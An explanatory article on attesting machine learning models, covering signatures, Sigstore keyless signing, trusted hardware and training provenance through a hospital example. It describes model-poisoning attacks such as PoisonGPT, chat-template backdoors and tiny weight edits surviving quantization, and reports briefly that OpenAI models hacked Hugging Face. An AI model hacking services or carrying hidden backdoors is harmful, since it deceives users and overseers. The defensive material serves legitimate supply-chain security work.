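# Attestation of machine learning models and systems: what signed evidence shows and what it assumes

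## What attestation is and which claims it can support

In computing, attestation means producing and checking signed statements about the state, identity or history of a system or file. For a machine learning model, a statement may cover the model's files, how they were made, or the hardware and software that run them. A signed statement that nobody has yet evaluated is called evidence.

Attestation was in use before it was applied to AI models. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, gave it a common vocabulary in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document describes a healthcare system that sends patient records to another machine only if there are grounds to think that machine is in a good state. It also describes a manufacturer that releases a machine learning model, or the key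 to an encrypted copy, only to devices that have passed such a check. In both cases, one party must decide whether to trust a machine it cannot inspect itself.

### A hospital, a supplier and a rented server

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters from patient records. It downloads 15 GB of files containing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone may copy. It pays a supplier to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on medical text. It then runs the result on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), rented from a cloud operator it does not fully trust.

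The hospital cannot watch the supplier work. The supplier could bill for a long training run but carry out a short one, start from an older base model, use patient data it had no right to use, or report the test score of a different version. The hospital would receive 15 GB of numbers whether or not the supplier had done any of this, and could not tell the difference by looking at them.

On an ordinary server, the cloud operator can read both the patient records and the model weights from memory, because it controls the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines. The operator could also save money by routing requests to a smaller, less capable model, which needs less GPU time, and the client may not notice a slightly worse discharge letter. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) starts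 from a client who wants assurance that nobody has made this substitution.

After a letter has harmed a patient, the hospital might prefer to show an inspector a different letter or a different version of the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers the same threat at a funding agency, where an insider could alter a model's scores before anyone records them. The supplier may worry that the hospital will copy the fine-tuned weights and pass them on.

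An outsider with sufficient access to a model hub could also swap the files that the hospital is about to download. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, says that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle have become popular for storing and distributing both because training is costly and complex. Hubs can be attacked like any other website, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models from OpenAI had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

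### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit of a model's weights produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, and guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who can choose both files needs only about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible. A hospital that has the right hash can therefore verify its entire download. Getting the right hash is harder, because an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can usually also replace the hash printed next to it.

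Digital signatures address this. The signer generates two linked keys, a secret private key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. From the private key and the hash H(*m*) of a file *m*, the signer computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ), which accepts if the signature matches both the key and the file and rejects otherwise. When the developer of the hospital's model signs a release, hashing the 15 GB takes time, but signing the resulting 32-byte hash is nearly instant. An intruder at the hub can still replace the files but cannot produce a signature that passes under the developer's public key.

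Now the hospital needs to know that the public key belongs to the developer. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer's key has its own certificate, and so on up a certificate chain to a root certificate that the hospital's software already holds. Browsers check websites the same way: an intermediate certificate authority signs the website's certificate, and the authority's own certificate leads to a root that the browser's maker has chosen to accept.

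Attestation still requires trust. A valid signature shows that somebody who had the private key signed this hash. Whether the signed statement is true depends on the signer's honesty and competence, and whether the named signer really signed it depends on whoever guards the key. The hospital cannot tell for itself whether these 15 billion bytes are the right ones, but it has some hope of judging whether the developer is reliable and careful with its keys. Relying on that judgment is usually worthwhile, because one key can cover thousands of files and the hospital knows whom to hold responsible. But if a single key is compromised, everything that depends on it becomes suspect.

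In October 2026 this happened to eMudhra, a certificate authority whose certificates chained to roots trusted by Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google's Chrome. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a web page documenting the case, traces it to the way the company generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates. Since April 2025, anyone could have recovered the keys from the certificates, which are public. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that recovery took less than a second. The person who reported the flaw proved it by signing a short message with each of the eight keys, producing valid signatures without eMudhra's involvement. An attacker could have used the same keys to impersonate any website.

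The repair did not reach all software. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the company blocked the hashes of the affected public keys, which protected Chrome's users without a browser update. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft also blocked the certificates within days. But many other programs never check lists of revoked certificates and would accept the bad ones until someone updated the software. A hospital IT department's script for checking model signatures could easily be one of them. Transparency logs, which are public append-only records of certificates or signatures, had no entries for these intermediates from the exposed period, so browsers that require a log entry appear to have been safe throughout.

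Signatures also depend on mathematics in which researchers can find weaknesses. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature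 algorithm, from March 15, 2027 (Google, 2026, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*).

Old attestation evidence is vulnerable to later breaks in the signature algorithm. An inspector may want to check, years afterward, which model wrote a letter. If the algorithm has been broken by then, a forger can produce a backdated record that passes the same check as the genuine one, unless someone logged or re-signed the original before the break.

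### Measurements, roots of trust and protected hardware

So far the hospital has only checked files, but to learn what a distant server is running, it needs measurements. A measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, recorded for later comparison with a reference value, which is the measurement expected of a genuine, approved system. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that starts in stages. Start-up code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before launching it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before launching that. A tampered kernel produces a different hash. The scheme works only if each stage measures the next before handing over control, and if the bootloader cannot edit the record about itself.

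The read-only memory is the root of trust in this example, the component whose correct behaviour everybody assumes because nothing beneath it can measure it. Every chain of measurements ends at such a component, and the hospital depends on someone outside the machine, normally the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

On a rented server, the measuring parts need protection from the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the owner and the operating system, and can sign reports about what it runs. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP extend this protection to a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The cloud operator's hypervisor still creates the virtual machine and can shut it down, but cannot read the patient records in its memory. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a comparable mode and sign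 their own reports. Signed evidence from a TEE or a GPU is generally called an attestation report, though Intel calls its version a quote.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a report to be true. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for attesting facts about large generative models, assumes an adversary who controls the host machine entirely. The system's TCB still includes Intel's processor and its TDX module, as well as NVIDIA's GPU hardware. The paper excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, and treats defences against side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces, as a separate problem. These assumptions are common in the field, but they matter more than usual for the hospital because the party it distrusts has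 physical access to the servers.

### Who does what in a remote attestation

RFC 9334 divides the work of attestation into roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. In the example, the attester is the confidential virtual machine together with its processor and GPU. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and issues a signed verdict. The relying party, here the hospital's records system, sends or withholds patient data based on that verdict.

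The verifier relies on two more parties. An endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, for example by issuing a certificate for a key whose private half exists only inside the chip. The endorsers for the hospital's server would be NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The chip makers would supply them for their firmware, and the supplier would do so for the server's software if it had built that software.

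In a typical exchange, the hospital sends a nonce, a fresh random value, and the processor returns a signed report containing the measurement and the nonce. According to Bicakci, the signature must then lead through a certificate chain to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh. Otherwise the operator could replay an old report from when the system was running approved software. If these checks pass, the hospital has evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software, but it must still decide how to act on that evidence. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it.

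One organisation may hold several roles, and the combination affects whom the hospital must trust. In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the server first gets a verdict from the verifier, then presents it to anyone who asks. Either model can use an independent verifier. If the cloud operator runs the verifier, however, the hospital has to trust the operator, as it would without attestation, unless it also demands evidence about the verifier. The hospital can avoid this by running its own verifier, but it still needs to get reference values from somewhere. A supplier that both builds the software and provides the reference values can get any program approved, including one that leaks records, unless somebody else inspects the code.

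An endorsement, such as a manufacturer's certificate, may cover every chip of a given type, so a report can pass verification even if it comes from a genuine processor in the wrong building. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with physical possession of a device can attempt a number of attacks, and that a verifier can respond by accepting only the keys of particular machines. A hospital that rents whatever server is free would find it hard to keep a list of those machines.

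### Four claims that people confuse

*Integrity* is the claim that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash used for comparison. If the file was fake when it was hashed, an exact copy of it will still pass the check.

*Authenticity* is the claim that the file comes from a named party. A signature supports both integrity and authenticity, which is probably why people confuse the two. An authentic file may still be the wrong one. For example, a version that the developer withdrew because of a dangerous fault still has the developer's valid signature.

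*Provenance* is the claim that somebody made the model in a stated way, from stated inputs. A file's hash cannot establish this. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that ties a deployed model to a verified file, but acknowledges that this does not show which datasets, transformations and alignment steps influenced the training. The paper proposes adding signed records of those steps and entering hashes of the training data in a transparency log before training begins, so that nobody can alter the record afterwards. Tools often handle file checking and provenance separately. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), new GPU code checks large files, while a separate framework called Atlas tracks where the models came from.

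A signed record of training is still only the supplier's claim, although the signature prevents the supplier from later denying having made it. Property attestation aims to provide stronger evidence by having the supplier run the training inside a TEE, which measures the operation, its inputs and its outputs and signs the measurements together. *PAL\*M*, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, defines a property as a meaningful relationship between those three, for instance that a specific fine-tuning program produced these weights from a specific base model and dataset. The supplier can no longer bill for a run that never took place, but it can still use a dataset full of errors, because the TEE measures the dataset as a hash, which identifies the data without describing their contents.

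*Execution* is the claim that this model, on this machine, produced this answer. A report on how the server started does not establish that claim. Suppose the hospital checks such a report at nine in the morning and finds no problem. By noon an attacker may have exploited a flaw in a machine learning library inside the virtual machine to replace the weights in memory or redirect requests to another model stored alongside the first. The nine o'clock measurement would stay the same. Chantasantitam and colleagues raise this objection to existing systems in their paper on output lineage and call for a proof of execution. For this, the server must show that it has the requested operation installed, that it carried out the operation when asked, and that nothing except the latest run of that operation modified the output.

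Good evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. A server can correctly run a model that the supplier trained on stolen records, or it can run a cheaper model in place of one with a sound training history. If the supplier's training record and the server's report contain the same hash of the fine-tuned weights, the hospital can connect the training history to the answer. A server report that covers only the operating system and the inference program does not provide that link.

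None of the four claims concerns quality either. Bicakci writes that, for grants, attestation can establish that the declared model and scoring rubric processed the unmodified proposal, but not whether the decision was good. Similarly, a discharge letter may contain the wrong dose even if the evidence behind it is flawless.

Anyone choosing a procedure should therefore write down the claim it must support before looking at products. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory constraints, states for each attestation which values go in, what the TEE computes, what signed statement comes out, and what a verifier may conclude if the signature is valid. The table below follows the same pattern for the hospital. Provenance and execution each take two rows because each has a weaker and a stronger kind of evidence.

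| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Who signs | Whom and what the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the file is unchanged | A matching hash, obtained separately from the file | Nobody, if the hash comes alone | The source of the hash and the channel it came through |
| Authenticity: the file comes from a named party | A signature over the file's hash, with a certificate chain or a public key already known | The model's developer, or the supplier for the fine-tuned version | The signer, whoever guards its key, and any certificate authority in the chain |
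| Provenance, on the maker's word | A signed record of the base model, data and training steps | The supplier | The supplier's honesty about every step, and its care with the key |
| Provenance, backed by hardware | A property attestation covering hashes of the training program, its inputs and the resulting weights | The TEE that ran the training, with a GPU report if a GPU took part | The chip makers, the authors of the measuring code, those with physical access to the machine, and whoever describes the data behind the hash |
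| Execution, at start-up only | An attestation report with a fresh nonce and the expected measurements, including one of the weights | The server's TEE and its GPU | The chip makers, the source of the reference values, the verifier, those with physical access, and the software's behaviour after launch |
| Execution, for a single answer | A report that ties together hashes of the request, the model and the answer, with proof that no other operation altered the answer | The server's TEE, with a GPU report if a GPU took part | The chip makers, the source of the reference values, the verifier, those with physical access, and the code that monitors each run |

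## Signing a model's files and checking the signature

The hospital needs one signature covering every file to be sure that its 15 GB download is complete, unaltered and from the right developer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, offers an open format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the format in June of that year. Two months earlier, model-signing, a free Python package for producing and checking the signatures, had reached version 1.0.

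### One signature for a folder of files

A language model comes as a folder, most of it taken up by the weights, which are usually split into several large files. The folder also includes a configuration file that describes the network's shape, a tokenizer that converts text into the numbers the model works on, and often a chat template, the fixed text that the software puts around each request. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites backdoors that work through the chat template alone, so an attacker does not have to change the weights. A hospital that compared only the hash of the largest weights file would miss these backdoors.

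Signing each file separately would cover everything, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix and match signed files. If the supplier had signed its March and June releases this way, a folder with June's weights and March's tokenizer would pass every check, although nobody had tested that combination. Hashing the whole folder as one long file prevents this, but then any edit to a one-page configuration file means hashing all 15 GB again. Hubs also often offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who wanted only one would have to download them all to check the signature.

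OMS signs a list instead. The tool hashes each file *f* and records the hash next to the file's path *p*, which gives a manifest:

M = [(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))]

It can hash a very large file in pieces so that several processor cores share the work. It writes the manifest in a fixed form, so the same files always give the same bytes, then signs it. In simplified form, the signature is σ = Sign(*sk*, H(M)).

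Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package's documentation, describes three layers around the manifest. The first is a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for claims about software. The second is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The third is a bundle that adds whatever else the checker needs, such as the signer's certificate. The tool saves the bundle as a separate file, named model.sig by default, and the developer uploads it beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works for any file format.

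To check the download, the tool first runs Verify(*pk*, H(M), σ) and stops if the signature fails. It then hashes the files on the hospital's disk to build a second manifest M′, and accepts the folder only if M′ = M.

### Whose key signs

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the choice of key determines whom the hospital must trust. A developer can generate a key pair and publish the public key. The developer can also keep the private key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it. Version 1.1.1 of the tool supports such devices, but only with keys on three NIST elliptic curves, none of which is part of the post-quantum standards.

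A larger organisation may prefer to give its signing team a certificate from its own certificate authority or a commercial one. The hospital then needs only the root certificate, and the organisation can replace a signing key without contacting every user.

With either method, somebody has to guard a secret for years. Keyless signing avoids this by relying on a login. Despite the name, it still uses a key, but the key exists only for the few moments it takes to sign. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs public services for keyless signing.

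| Method | What the hospital needs beforehand | What an attacker would have to take over | How the theft might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own key pair | The developer's public key, from a trustworthy source | The private key | The developer notices and announces it |
| Organisational certificate | The root certificate and the name to expect | The private key or the certificate authority | A revocation notice, if the hospital's software looks for one |
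| Keyless signing | The signer's login identity, the login provider's name and Sigstore's root keys | The login account, the login provider or Sigstore's certificate authority | An unexpected entry in a public log, if somebody is watching |

### Keyless signing, from login to log entry

Suppose an engineer at the supplier signs the fine-tuned model. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the components that identity-based signing systems share: a signing tool, a login provider, a certificate issuer and a log. With Sigstore, the steps are as follows.

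1. The tool opens a login page, where the engineer can use a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The login provider returns a signed token that names the account.
2. The tool generates a new key pair on the engineer's computer.
3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
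4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key. Nobody needs that key again.
5. The tool submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. It stores the entry's time, and a proof that the entry is in the log, in the bundle.

An automated training pipeline can also log in, and its certificate then names a code repository and a script instead of a person. A company that wants to keep its signing events out of public view can run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor.

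The hospital will normally check the signature long after the certificate has expired. The log entry's timestamp makes this possible by showing that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. Someone who recovered the engineer's old private key a year later could sign with it, but could not get a log entry dated within the certificate's validity period.

A transparency log works only if outsiders can confirm that an entry is in it and that the operator has not changed older entries. These logs usually use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, repeating this until one root hash remains, and signs that root. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof takes less than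 a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with everything that was in yesterday's. The operator cannot produce this second proof after deleting or editing an old entry, so anyone who kept yesterday's signed root can expose the change.

The operator could still show one version of the log to the hospital and another to the supplier, and the two parties would notice only if they or somebody else compared roots. When version 1.0 of the tool came out, Google wrote that the public log makes such split-view attacks impossible, which seems too strong. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Rekor and Fulcio might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

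A log does not prevent theft either. If an intruder takes over the engineer's Google account, Fulcio will issue a genuine certificate, and files the intruder signs will pass the hospital's check. But the intruder has to leave a public entry under the engineer's name, whereas a thief with a copied key file would not. This entry helps the supplier only if someone there checks the log for entries the supplier did not make. Sigstore advises signers to do this, and in October 2025 it was still developing a program to automate the search.

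### Checking the hospital's 15 GB

Checking the model takes less time than downloading it. Downloading the hospital's 15 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes two minutes. *Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of 8,623 MB, took up to 26 seconds on a workstation's main processor, depending on the algorithm. At that rate, about 330 MB per second, hashing 15 GB would take about 45 seconds. An older table from the signing project, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14 GB model. That is nearly 8 GB per second, which presumably requires many cores and very fast storage, or files already in memory.

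If one byte in a weights file changes, the signature still passes because the signed manifest is intact, but the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the tool rejects the folder. Red Hat demonstrated a similar failure with one of IBM's Granite models. It signed the model, checked it successfully, then deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message did not name the missing file, so an administrator could not have told an incomplete download from an attack.

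Adding a file also makes the check fail, because M′ then contains a pair that M does not. This matters because some weight formats allow a file to run code when software loads it. A script that checks only the files on the signed list would not detect the extra one. Renaming a file also causes a failure, even though its contents and hash are the same, because M′ contains the new path instead of the old one. Changing a file's date has no effect, since the manifest contains only paths and hashes.

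*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking each model against a written deployment policy, even if its signature is valid. The policy might ban the risky pickle format regardless of who signed the model.

### Naming the expected signer

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore and publishes the command for checking the signatures, although it still calls the feature experimental. Before running the command, users must make sure they have fetched the large weights files and have not added, removed or modified anything.

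| Setting | IBM's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | model.sig | Selects the bundle to check |
| Ignored paths | .git and .gitattributes | Leaves the version-control system's own files out of the comparison |
| Identity | Granite.Preview@ibm.com | Accepts only a certificate for this account |
| Identity provider | IBM's own login server | Accepts only a certificate that rests on a login at this server |

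The expected identity matters most. Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so an intruder who replaced the Granite files could sign the replacements and upload a valid bundle. A check that accepted any valid signer would print "Verification succeeded". With IBM's settings, the same bundle fails because the certificate names the wrong account. The provider has to match too, because a badly run or malicious login server might let a stranger register IBM's address. The tool has no default for either setting because the user has to choose whom to trust. For the same reason, the Coalition for Secure AI tells users to decide whether they accept the signer before they compare files.

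Ignored paths can let unsigned files go unnoticed. The tool skips git's own files by default, which is usually harmless. But an administrator tired of failed checks might add a whole folder of scripts to the list of ignored paths, and the tool would then report success whatever was placed in that folder. A hospital can avoid this by copying only the files in the signed manifest to the folder from which the server loads the model.

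### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed what can happen when users do not check where a model comes from. *PoisonGPT* describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it produced false information on one subject and performed as before on others. Its output named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the edit. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, they then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in EleutherAI.

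Google argued later that year that signatures make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. This is true when an intruder replaces the files on EleutherAI's real page. If EleutherAI had signed the originals and the user checked that EleutherAI was the signer, the replacement would fail the check.

Huynh and Hardouin's attack used a fake page and left the real one untouched. A user who landed on the fake page would have found either no signature, which was normal in 2023, or a valid signature from the attackers' own account. Only a user who had already decided to accept signatures from EleutherAI's identity alone would have been safe. Copying the expected identity from the fake page would have given no protection, because the attackers controlled that page. Tracing the signer may not help much, since it leads to a login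 account that an attacker could have opened under a false name.

If someone had made the edit inside EleutherAI before the files were signed, every check would have passed. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to sign as soon as training ends, and again at publication, to give insiders less opportunity to change the model in between.

### Converted and quantized copies

A signature covers exact bytes, so it no longer applies after even a deliberate change to the model. When the supplier fine-tunes the hospital's model, the developer's signature no longer matches the weights, and the supplier has to sign a new manifest. Provenance records address whether the new weights came from the old ones.

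Quantization raises the same difficulty for far more users. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, but many people run copies with about four bits per weight to save memory. Someone other than the developer typically makes these copies. Liu and Tsai explain that this person can sign the copy, but the signature proves only who published it. A dishonest converter can also sign a backdoored copy.

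A sceptical user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes if the same inputs always gave the same output. Liu and Tsai tested whether this is feasible for GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable. None recorded the full conversion environment, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

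Such details change the result because of rounding. Some processors compute *a* × *b* + *c* in a single step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two candidate scaling factors for a block of weights are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program chooses and therefore which numbers it stores. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. Once they also matched the rounding setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

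A single compiler option fixed part of this problem by making the 4-bit conversions agree across the two types of processor. In the one model tested, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an insignificant 0.06%. The calibration data, which the program uses to judge which weights matter most, are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text and matched none of the 186 entries exactly. Using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of parameters). Publishers would therefore have to supply the original calibration file along with its hash.

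Accepting small differences in a model's weights as harmless rounding is risky, as Liu and Tsai show. By making many tiny changes to the weights for a single word, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was small enough to pass their statistical tests for tampering. The method worked best for promoting a word that was already fairly likely in the model's output, which in a discharge letter could be the name of a similar drug.

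Checking a random sample of the file does not solve the problem. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the user recomputes *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study has roughly 4.3 million blocks of 4-bit weights. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the user must recompute about 127,000. For a single altered block, the user must recompute 95% of the file. The hospital would do better to check the signed 16-bit weights, run the conversion itself and sign the result with its own key.

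### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has adopted OMS most fully. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, and marked each with a "Signed" badge. The signature on NGC's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA released that copy, not that Meta did. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal earlier tampering. NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the certificate from NGC, so anyone who controlled the catalogue could replace both the certificate and the model. A hospital should therefore get the certificate once, confirm it through a source other than NGC, and keep it.

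Google has built OMS into Kaggle, its model hub, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined some 100,000 Hugging Face model repositories that were active in 2023. Of their 2.02 million commits, or recorded changes, about 1,240 had a signature, less than 0.1%. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, and outsiders could not find out what was wrong with the rest because it did not publish its users' public keys. These signatures were on individual changes and were made before OMS existed, so the share of models with an OMS signature today may be quite different.

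The same study suggests that requiring signatures would raise the figure more than publicity or good tools would. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one in 2023. On Docker Hub, which provides a dedicated signing tool but leaves its use optional, every signature was valid but only 1.0% of releases had one. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier, had no discernible effect on signing rates.

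A signature is also useless if nobody checks it, and nothing visible happens when a user skips the check. Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 problem reports, filed between November 2021 and November 2025, from five families of keyless or similar signing tools. The reports clustered around command-line tools, policy configuration, and verification. With keyless signing, developers no longer have to guard keys, but someone has to specify which identities to accept. Kalu and colleagues warn that users who find this too hard may configure it wrongly or leave it out.

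Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that automates checking models on Kubernetes, a system for running software on servers. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model when it reaches a hub, when somebody selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. The hospital should also check the model each time its server loads it, because the file may have changed since the last check. An intruder on the server could still change the file between the check and the loading. *Sentry* closes that gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, and its method ran 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. It still assumes that the machine doing the hashing can be trusted, which the hospital cannot assume of a rented server.

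## Recording how a model was made

The supplier's signature shows the hospital who released the fine-tuned weights, but not which base model the supplier started from or which medical text it used. That information comes from a provenance record, a signed statement about one step in making the model that identifies the step's inputs and outputs by hash. When the output in one record appears as an input in the next, the hospital can trace the file on its server back to the original download.

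The method comes from ordinary software, where a build system turns source code into a finished program and can sign a record of the build. In 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency, meaning material the build uses. Google argued that nobody can reliably find tampering by inspecting a finished model, so users need to know how it was made.

### The in-toto statement

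The most common format for such records is the in-toto statement, which OMS also uses for its manifest of file hashes. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's four fields.

| Field | Content | In a fine-tuning record |
|---|---|---|
| _type | The version of the format | Version 1 |
| subject | The files that the statement is about, each with its hash | The fine-tuned weights |
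| predicateType | An address that identifies the kind of claim | Build provenance |
| predicate | The claim itself | The inputs, the settings and the system that ran the job |

A checker matches a record to a file by hash alone and can ignore the file's name, so renaming a different file does not make the record match it. A record may list several hashes of one file, made with different algorithms, and a match on any of them is enough. This is risky if the checker still accepts an old algorithm such as SHA-1, because a supplier could prepare two datasets with the same SHA-1 hash and swap them.

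Many tools write the predicate in a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines. One part lists the external parameters, the choices made by whoever ordered the job, such as the number of passes over the data. Another lists the resolved dependencies, the files that the job fetched, with their addresses and hashes. These should include the base model and the dataset. A third part identifies the builder, the platform that ran the job and wrote the record.

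### Three records for the hospital's model

Suppose the supplier cleans a collection of anonymised discharge letters and fine-tunes the base model on them. The hospital then quantizes the fine-tuned model on its own computers. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data preparation | Supplier | Raw letters 3e91, cleaning script 88d0 | Training set a41f |
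| 2. Fine-tuning | Supplier | Base model 5b2c, training set a41f, training script e607 | Fine-tuned weights c9d3 |
| 3. Quantization | Hospital | Fine-tuned weights c9d3, conversion program 17fa | 4-bit weights 60be |

The hospital checks the chain from the end. It hashes the file on its server, gets 60be, and finds record 3. After checking the signature, it looks for a record with c9d3 as its output, which is record 2, and goes on in the same way. Eventually it reaches files that no record produced: the raw letters, the base model and the programs. It has to accept these on other grounds. For the base model, it can compare 5b2c with the developer's signed manifest. If *A* is the set of starting materials that the hospital accepts, the chain holds when every input *h* of every record R*ₖ* satisfies

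*h* ∈ outputs(R*ⱼ*) for some earlier record R*ⱼ*, or *h* ∈ *A*

The hospital should also decide in advance who may sign each step. Otherwise an intruder could insert their own record between two genuine ones.

Suppose an employee of the supplier replaces the training set with a cheaper one, whose hash is f270, just before fine-tuning. The training platform hashes whatever it reads, so record 2 lists f270. The different data also produce different weights, say with hash 94ab, which the hospital's record 3 lists as its input. All three signatures are valid, and records 2 and 3 match. Records 1 and 2 do not match, because record 1 lists a41f as its output and no record lists f270 as an output. Checking the supplier's signature on the file would not have revealed the swap, since the supplier did sign these weights.

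A dishonest supplier could hide the swap by writing a new record 1 with f270 as its output. The chain would then lead back to different raw letters, and the hospital would notice only if it had already written 3e91 into the contract.

The supplier could also train on f270 but enter a41f in record 2. Every hash would match and every signature would pass, even though the record was false. The hospital could not detect this by checking the records. It could only ask what wrote record 2 and whether the supplier could influence it.

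### What SLSA asks of the system that writes the record

SLSA's *Build* track ranks records on this question using four levels. The last column below shows how each level applies to the supplier's fine-tuning job.

| Level | Requirement for the recording system | For the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The hospital may get no record |
| L1 | It automatically records who ran the build, the process and the main inputs | The supplier's script writes a list, possibly incomplete and unsigned |
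| L2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record itself | A training service signs, but the supplier's code may be able to reach the signing key |
| L3 | The platform also separates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from steps that the user defines | The training script can neither sign nor rewrite its own record |

SLSA calls an L1 record "trivial to bypass or forge". Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one, and forging an L3 record takes exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities. The supplier that entered a41f by hand would have to exploit such a flaw to do the same on an L3 platform.

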